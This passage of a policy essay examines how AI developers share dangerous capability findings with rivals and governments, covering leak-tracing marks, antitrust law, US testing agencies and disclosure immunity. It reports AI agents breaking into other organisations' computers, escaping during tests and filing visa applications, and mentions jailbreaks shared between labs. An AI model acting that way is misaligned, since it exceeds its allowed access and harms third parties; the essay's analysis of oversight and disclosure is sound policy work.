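The third category covers dangerous capability findings themselves. Members promise to use what they learn only for safety or security, and only for nine purposes: detecting threats, developing models more safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and fixing flaws in their own systems.

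Some of these purposes are hard to separate from ordinary development, since researchers can also use a test for dangerous abilities to learn how to make a model better at legitimate work. For such misuse, a detection probability of 0.05 may be more realistic than 0.2.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published after the first year, says that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It says they have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions in biology and computer security that could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. In May 2026 the Forum added that the exchange had led to concrete safety improvements at member companies.

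The Forum published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much each member contributed. Most of its examples involve information that is fairly easy to share. A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, which gives the recipients their own reason to keep it quiet and fix the weakness. The examples don't show whether members would share an elicitation method that gave one of them a commercial lead.

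The Forum plans to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership and is exploring exchanges with governments. It also wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. An offender would lose more by being excluded from a larger group, though each new member would probably add less to that loss than the one before, because their findings would overlap. Leaks would also be harder to trace in a larger group.

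Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, noted that there were "very few public details" about how the agreement works. In its later descriptions, the Forum still doesn't explain who decides whether a member has broken the terms, what the penalty is, whether anyone checks how members use what they receive, or whether a member that never contributes information can keep receiving it. Without these details, nobody outside the group can judge whether the threat of exclusion exists or is strong enough.

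Members have other reasons to behave well, because several of them supply one another with money or computing power. But these ties could also make it harder to expel a member. A lab that trains its models on another member's computers would hesitate to vote to expel that member.

### Marking copies to trace a leak

A group can't exclude the member that leaked a finding until it knows which member did it. To find out, the holder can send each recipient a slightly different copy, record the differences, and check any leaked copy against that record. If a report has seven places where either of two wordings would do, the holder can make 2^7, or 128, distinct versions, enough for every member of MAPP.

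Markers in the code leaked in 2012 indicated that it had passed through Microsoft. But markers that are the same in every copy can't show which member leaked it, and Microsoft never revealed how it identified DPTech.

Two recipients can defeat simple marks by comparing their copies and changing every passage that differs. Cryptographers have designed codes that still identify at least one colluder, but the number of marks must grow roughly with the square of the number of colluders, and a short report may not have room for them. A single recipient could also remove any mark that depends on the wording by asking a language model to rewrite the report.

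Marks in the substance of a finding are harder to remove. A holder with 100 working jailbreaks could give each partner a different random half. If ten of them later appeared online, the chance that any given innocent partner had received all ten would be about one in a thousand. But no partner could test its safeguards against the whole set. The holder should never plant errors in anything the recipient relies on, such as repair instructions.

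A mark identifies whose copy leaked but not who leaked it. A hacker may have stolen the copy, in which case a short exclusion for carelessness might be fairer than a permanent one. The holder has every version, so it could also frame a rival by publishing the rival's copy. An independent body could prevent this by preparing and sending the copies without showing the holder which version went to whom.

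Marking copies can make exclusion much more effective against leaks. If marking raised the detection probability from 0.2 to 0.6, a lab facing a temptation of 6 would need to expect only one further finding instead of three. But marking does not reveal misuse inside a lab, where researchers can apply an idea without copying any text. It therefore supports a promise not to disclose a finding much better than a promise to restrict its use.

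### Antitrust law

Agreements between competitors also carry a legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some of these, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that legal uncertainty can deter labs from cooperating on safety, even where a court would eventually side with them. Felstead suggests this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025, but the wish to protect unreleased products would explain it equally well.

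The antitrust risk depends on what the labs promise. A promise to keep a shared jailbreak secret restricts competition very little, but a promise to act on a finding can restrict it a great deal. If several labs agree to stop developing a type of model once one of them finds a dangerous capability, they are agreeing to limit output, which antitrust law normally forbids. Felstead thinks such a pause might be the most useful safety measure available and also one of the hardest to defend in court.

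Expelling a member may also create a legal problem, because a joint refusal to deal with a competitor can be an illegal boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a purchasing cooperative had expelled an office-supply retailer without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something its competitors needed. A group of the leading AI developers might be more likely than a cooperative of stationers to have one of these. Written rules and a fair hearing would probably make an expulsion easier to defend, though the Court did not require them.

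Felstead discusses four ways to reduce the uncertainty.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Apply the rule of reason, and ordinary instead of triple damages, to pauses that address a specific risk | Congress must act, since the law now excludes limits on output |
| Copy the exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exempt exchanges of information about AI risks | Congress must act |
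| Issue new guidelines for collaboration between competitors | Replace guidelines that the government withdrew in December 2024, with explicit protection for safety research | Guidelines don't bind courts or private plaintiffs |
| Ask the Justice Department for a "business review" | Tell labs how the department views a specific plan | Labs must seek a review for each plan |

A business review is the most practical of these options for now, because it needs no new law and the labs could ask about their expulsion rules at the same time. The 2015 Act is a useful model for sharing, but Congress has kept it in force only through short extensions. Broad exemptions are also risky, because a few dominant companies could use safety as a pretext to slow competition or keep newcomers out. Felstead accepts that the industry shows signs of concentration and proposes that any exemption for pauses be narrow,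 temporary and open to review.

An antitrust exemption for sharing might not cover a joint decision to stop sharing with one member. Labs could reduce that risk by letting each lab decide for itself whether to stop sending its own findings to a recipient it no longer trusts. An offender could then lose most of its access without a vote. The labs would still need a way to tell each other about a breach, and if they all cut off the same rival a week later, a court might suspect that they had agreed to do it.

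## When the recipient is a government

Courts, deposits and exclusion work only if someone can penalize the recipient for a breach, which is hard to do when the recipient is a government. A government makes the law that courts apply, and can change it after learning the finding. Its leaders leave office, and their successors may not know what their predecessors promised. An agency that receives a finding can pass it to another agency with different aims, and officials can use the finding to fine or restrict the company that disclosed it.

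The threat of exclusion from future sharing is weaker against a government, because it can demand findings that a lab no longer volunteers. In the earlier example, a recipient that gains 10 from each finding and faces a detection probability of 0.2 must expect three more findings before the threat offsets a temptation of 6. If a government could get 70 percent of that value by compulsion, it would lose only 3 per finding and would have to expect ten more. But officials can demand only what they suspect exists, and just a few researchers may know about a new elicitation method.

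### Britain's atomic research, 1940–1958

Britain learned how little a government's promise can be worth when it shared its early work on the atomic bomb with the United States. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. The true figure was higher, but they were right that a bomb was possible. That autumn a mission under Sir Henry Tizard took many of Britain's military secrets to Washington, including its radar and uranium research, without insisting on particular secrets in return. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD committee concluded that a bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. Its report helped persuade Roosevelt's advisers to begin a full-scale programme.

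Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that October. Britain, which was ahead, replied coolly. By the following summer the Americans were overtaking it, and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was a "dwindling asset". In January 1943 the Americans stopped sharing anything that Britain could not use during the war.

Churchill and Roosevelt restored the exchange in August 1943 with the secret Quebec Agreement. The agreement contained all three kinds of promise that holders of findings now seek.

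| Promise | Kind | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| To tell no other country without the partner's consent | Silence | Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, was already passing secrets to the Soviet Union |
| To use the bomb against others only with the partner's consent | Restricted use | Britain consented to its use on Japan in 1945 and gave up this right in 1948 |
| To exchange information fully between scientists doing the same work | Action | Congress ended most of the exchange in 1946 |

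In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a memorandum at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, that extended full atomic collaboration between their governments beyond the defeat of Japan "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials could not find their copy. Someone had filed it with the papers of his naval aide, apparently because the project's code name, Tube Alloys, sounded like ship equipment.

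Truman signed a new statement in November 1945 in favour of "full and effective cooperation", then refused to help Britain build an atomic plant because he did not think the statement covered it. In August 1946 he signed the McMahon Act, which banned giving other countries information about atomic weapons. Almost nobody in Congress knew of the Quebec Agreement. When Churchill showed it to Senator Brien McMahon in 1952, McMahon reportedly said there would have been no Act if Congress had seen it.

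The change of president was only one of Britain's problems. Britain had disclosed its most valuable findings before setting any terms, and had turned down a partnership while it still had the lead. Its later agreements were made in secret between two men, so Congress could break them without realising. American opinion also hardened when Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed secrets to the Soviet Union, was arrested while Congress was considering the bill.

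Hold-up followed in January 1948, when Britain gave up its say over the use of the bomb and its share of two years' uranium from the Congo in return for information on a short list of topics. But British scientists still had the knowledge they had gained at Los Alamos, despite the McMahon Act, and it helped Britain test its own bomb in October 1952.

Cooperation resumed in 1958. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik the previous October, and in November Britain had successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. Congress then amended the law to allow the sharing of weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own, a condition that only Britain met. The next day the two governments signed a mutual defence agreement, which is still in force. This time Congress had approved the exchange, and both sides had something to lose if it stopped. The law probably mattered less than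 Britain's progress, without which Congress would have had little reason to change it.

In 1941, Britain was better off sharing its findings, even on poor terms, than keeping quiet, because it feared a German bomb and could hardly build its own factories under air attack. Its clearer mistake was to refuse a partnership when it had the most to offer.

### Agreements with the Commerce Department's testing centre

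AI developers have chosen to deal mainly with one small American agency. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models through what is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These provide for tests before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

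CAISI was an attractive recipient. It had technical staff, it belonged to a standards institute that does not regulate companies, and it published much of its work. Within months, developers were dealing with a rather different body:

- **April:** The White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started.
- **May:** White House officials told the centre to take down its announcement of that month's agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.
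- **June:** Officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models, as Hindustan Times also reports.
- **October:** The administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to its science adviser and the National Cyber Director, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* recounts.
- **November:** Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

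The last of these comes from Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, which adds that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had no permanent director. Some critics quoted in the article fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's results to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

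The change in the agency's role matters to the holder of a finding even if every tester stays honest. A lab that gave its model to technicians with no power over its release may now be informing the people who decide whether the lab can release it. A contract can name the agency that will receive a finding, but stopping a president from reorganising that agency is much harder.

### Executive Order 14409

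Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, directing several agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The NSA director decides which models qualify. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

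The order, published on the White House website, makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. As written, these requirements cover promises to keep information confidential and restrict its use. The order does not commit the government to act, for example by setting a deadline for finishing its tests or fixing the problems they reveal.

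Two other clauses limit the order. Under the first, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Under the second, which is standard in executive orders, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its staff. A developer therefore cannot sue under the order if an agency ignores the confidentiality terms, though a separate signed agreement might give the developer a claim.

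Officials completed the framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. An official told Axios that the government doesn't have to broadcast the framework just because it is unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

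In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The threshold should stay secret because a developer or a foreign state could learn from it what American agencies can and cannot withstand. The case for keeping the confidentiality terms secret is weaker. Publishing them would reveal nothing about any model and would let outsiders see whether the government had broken them. Secrecy also creates the same problem as under the Quebec Agreement, since Congress may legislate without knowing what officials have promised. Five Democratic senators have written to ask how the White House evaluates models, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026).

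In the same article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubts that the scheme is voluntary in practice. She argues that once the White House believes a model threatens national security, its developer cannot realistically refuse. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner individually.

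### What a broken promise might cost the government

A holder may be able to claim compensation even when it cannot prevent a breach. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned test data that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. Congress had changed the law to let the agency disclose some of the data and use it in judging competitors' products. The US Supreme Court held that whether Monsanto could claim compensation depended on when it had submitted each item.

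| Date of submission | What the law then promised | Could Monsanto claim compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, if the agency's use or disclosure broke that promise |
| From October 1978 | Use and disclosure on stated terms | No |

Monsanto had a claim only where a statute had given it good reason to expect secrecy. By that reasoning, a promise made under an order that disclaims all enforceable rights is probably worth much less than one made by Congress. Compensation would also not help anyone else endangered by the disclosure.

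### The shutdown of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced a leading AI model offline because of a finding that its developer had not shared. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, after telling the government of its plans several times and hearing no objection. Two days later Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main business partners, called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found.

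Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and, without explaining the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and its underlying model, Mythos 5. A letter early that evening imposed export controls. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic now needed approval before any foreign national could use the models, and that violations could bring criminal penalties. Many of Anthropic's own employees are foreign nationals. The company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

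The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. A security expert who had read Amazon's report agreed that the response was out of proportion. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and had acted only after it refused.

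The models returned on 1 July. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites a US official who said CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and required more. So CAISI, the testing centre to which Anthropic had voluntarily given its model, also helped decide when Anthropic could sell it again.

The finding came from Amazon, so the government was not punishing Anthropic for its own candour. The case may still affect what labs choose to share. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, quotes Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, who warned that the directive could discourage developers from being open with the government. It could also encourage openness, because a lab that expects a partner to report a weakness has good reason to report it first, with its own account of the severity and a plan for repairs.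 But Anthropic's earlier notices had not protected it, so it could not count on being treated better for speaking up.

### Withholding models from Britain

A government can also interfere with a holder's dealings with other recipients. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has long received many AI models for testing before their release, under voluntary arrangements. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard.

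AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that it would not get the models the two companies launched on 22 September. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official as saying the reason was to make US systems secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, launched on 1 September, from every organisation outside the United States.

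The American position can be defended on the grounds that every extra recipient is another possible leak, and that a model that can attack computers gives its first users an advantage. But the delay also had a downside for Americans, because AISI has far more money than CAISI and might have found dangers that CAISI missed. An ally that loses access without warning also has less reason to share its own findings.

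On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) notes that the administration and both companies did not immediately comment. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the change to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. It is unclear whether American agencies still expect to test each model first.

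The dispute lasted weeks, whereas the break over atomic research lasted 12 years. One likely reason is that in 2026 officials had only made a request, which they could withdraw without asking Congress. They could renew it just as easily. AISI has no legal right to its access, which depends on American companies' goodwill and a foreign government's tolerance.

### Disclosures that led to investigations

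By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI faced official inquiries after a series of incidents in which their AI agents entered other organisations' computers. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, was seeking documents about such incidents and the companies' safeguards. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

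It is tempting to conclude that the companies suffered for being honest, but officials learned of these matters in several ways.

| Matter | How it came out | Did the company volunteer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of Fable 5, June | Amazon told US officials | No |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face detected and disclosed it, then OpenAI named its own models as the cause | Only the explanation |
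| Three similar break-ins by Anthropic's models | Anthropic confirmed them after OpenAI's disclosure | Apparently, though under greater scrutiny |
| Access to files on an Australian government website | Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI model was responsible | Unclear |
| Visa applications by an Anthropic test model | Anthropic told the State Department in October | Yes |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government | Yes |

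The visa case is the clearest test of how the American government treats a company that discloses an incident. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and the rest in August. Officials had processed none of them, and the model had not broken into any government system. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, said that companies must report and fix such incidents. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the task force's statement specified no penalties. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that this was the task force's first action and that the Anthropic incident prompted it.

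Anthropic's disclosure therefore led to a duty for every lab, and no fine for Anthropic is known. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force also warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". That complaint has some basis, since the first application was five months old, but the delay is easier to excuse if Anthropic had only just discovered the application. The duty's legal force is doubtful, since the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October.

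Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system through which labs will warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A report of a jailbreak can contain most of a dangerous finding. If the system treats such a report like an incident notice, labs could lose the chance to negotiate who reads it.

The consequence was milder when the labs came forward about the cryptographic weaknesses. The government asked them to pause or restrict the research. A recipient that takes a finding seriously will sometimes ask for something the holder dislikes, and this alone does not make the disclosure a mistake.

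The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers tests in which agents escaped. If they are right, the European Commission may be unable to use the Act to punish conduct that the companies have disclosed. If the exemption doesn't cover those tests, a lab that discovers an escape during testing will have to consider a possible fine before disclosing it.

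### Laws that keep a finding confidential

Several laws restrict what officials may do with a company's secrets. Most protect the company from publication but not from the officials who receive the information.

The EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets and source code. When they enforce the Act, they may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it. These promises are unusually specific, but nobody can verify that an official has kept no copy. They also do not stop the Commission from using the information in a case against the company that supplied it, and fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

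**California's SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. This second duty comes closest to compelling the disclosure of capability findings, since it applies before anything has gone wrong. The public cannot obtain either kind of report under the state's public-records law, but the state may pass them to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law also protects certain whistleblowers, and a large developer that breaks it can face a penalty of up to $1 million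 per violation.

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts classified information, trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner treats it as private and the government has promised to keep it private. A holder of findings should therefore get a written assurance before sharing them. Under a separate criminal law, the Trade Secrets Act, federal employees who disclose companies' secrets without legal authority face up to a year in prison.

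The changes at CAISI could affect this protection, depending on which office keeps a document. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its records are subject to FOIA. The White House science office's records are too. Lawfare's *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* explains that the National Cyber Director's records are not, because the director only advises the president and has no independent authority. A lab might welcome an exemption for its elicitation method, but it could also hide evidence that officials had ignored a warning.

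The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further than the other laws. It exempts the information it covers from public-records requests, protects companies from lawsuits over sharing it properly, and preserves trade-secret protection. It also comes close to a statutory promise of restricted use, because it limits the purposes for which federal agencies may use the information and generally bars regulators from using it to act against the sharer's lawful activities.

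The Act covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". A software flaw clearly fits, and a jailbreak that enables hacking probably does. A finding that a model can help someone make a pathogen almost certainly does not. A lab would need legal advice before relying on the Act to share a general elicitation method.

The Act could also lapse again. Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and its latest short extension runs only to 11 December 2026. If it expires, its protections will still cover information that companies have already shared under it. Any new law should do the same, because a holder cannot take a finding back after sharing it.

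| Protection | Limits publication? | Limits use against the holder? | Covers biological capability findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | No | Yes, for models within its scope |
| SB 53 | Yes | No | Yes, if they bear on catastrophic risk |
| FOIA exemptions | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2015 cybersecurity Act | Yes | Partly | Almost certainly not |
| Executive Order 14409 | Subject to unpublished terms | Subject to unpublished terms | Only if the model also qualifies through its hacking abilities |

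### The case for immunity

The main argument for protecting those who disclose is that a lab can avoid legal trouble by not testing its models. If a developer tests its model and records that it can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the record could later serve as evidence in court that the company knew of the danger. A developer that never ran the test has no such record. Unless the law requires testing, or protects those who test and report, a cautious lawyer might advise less testing.

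Aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976. American pilots can report safety incidents to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, may not use these reports in enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days. The arrangement works partly because pilots report to an agency that does not punish them. CAISI was fairly close to that model before its staff began answering to the White House.

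How much protection a lab might need depends on the penalty it expects for staying silent. Suppose one of its agents has broken into another company's computers, the chance that this will come out anyway is 0.2, and the penalty would then be 50. The expected penalty for silence is 10, so, leaving aside its conscience and reputation, the lab will report the break-in only if the penalty for reporting is below 10. If better protection for whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery to 0.4, the lab would report at any penalty below 20.

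### The case against immunity

The obvious objection is that immunity lets companies escape responsibility for harm they caused. A lab that expects no penalty once it confesses has less reason to secure its tests. It could also report a problem just before a journalist or prosecutor exposed it.

In 1906, a judge dismissed price-fixing charges against individual executives of several American meatpackers because the executives had already given information to a federal bureau investigating the industry. Critics called this an "immunity bath". Congress quickly limited immunity to people who testified or produced evidence under oath in response to a subpoena.

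Partial immunity can encourage disclosure. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that a government can set the penalty for those who report themselves at about what they would face on average if they stayed silent. In the example, a penalty of 9 for a lab that reports itself would make disclosure worthwhile, and the lab would still have nearly as much reason to prevent the break-in as before. Officials cannot estimate the chance of discovery that precisely, but they can offer a large, published discount for prompt reports and withhold it from companies that wait until exposure is likely.

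Another safeguard is to protect the report but not the facts in it. Prosecutors could not use a lab's disclosure as evidence, but they could bring a case based on what they learned independently, for example from a victim or a whistleblower. This would prevent a lab from including its misconduct in a long submission and then claiming that every fact in it was protected. The safeguard would help OpenAI very little in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, since the victim had its own evidence.

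These protections suit incidents better than capability findings, because discovering what a model can do is usually not an offence. A lab with a dangerous finding mostly fears that officials will block the model's release, and no sensible immunity could prevent that. If a model can help someone start an epidemic, the government must be able to act on the warning no matter who gave it. The law should also leave a developer liable if it knew of the danger and released the model without adequate safeguards.

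The law can offer such a lab a fair procedure. In its statement on the Fable 5 directive, Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but asks for a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. That could mean a right to see the evidence, a short deadline for a decision and a chance to fix the problem before a release is blocked, with an exception for emergencies. A lab would still risk losing a release by coming forward, but it would know who could stop the model, on what grounds and for how long.
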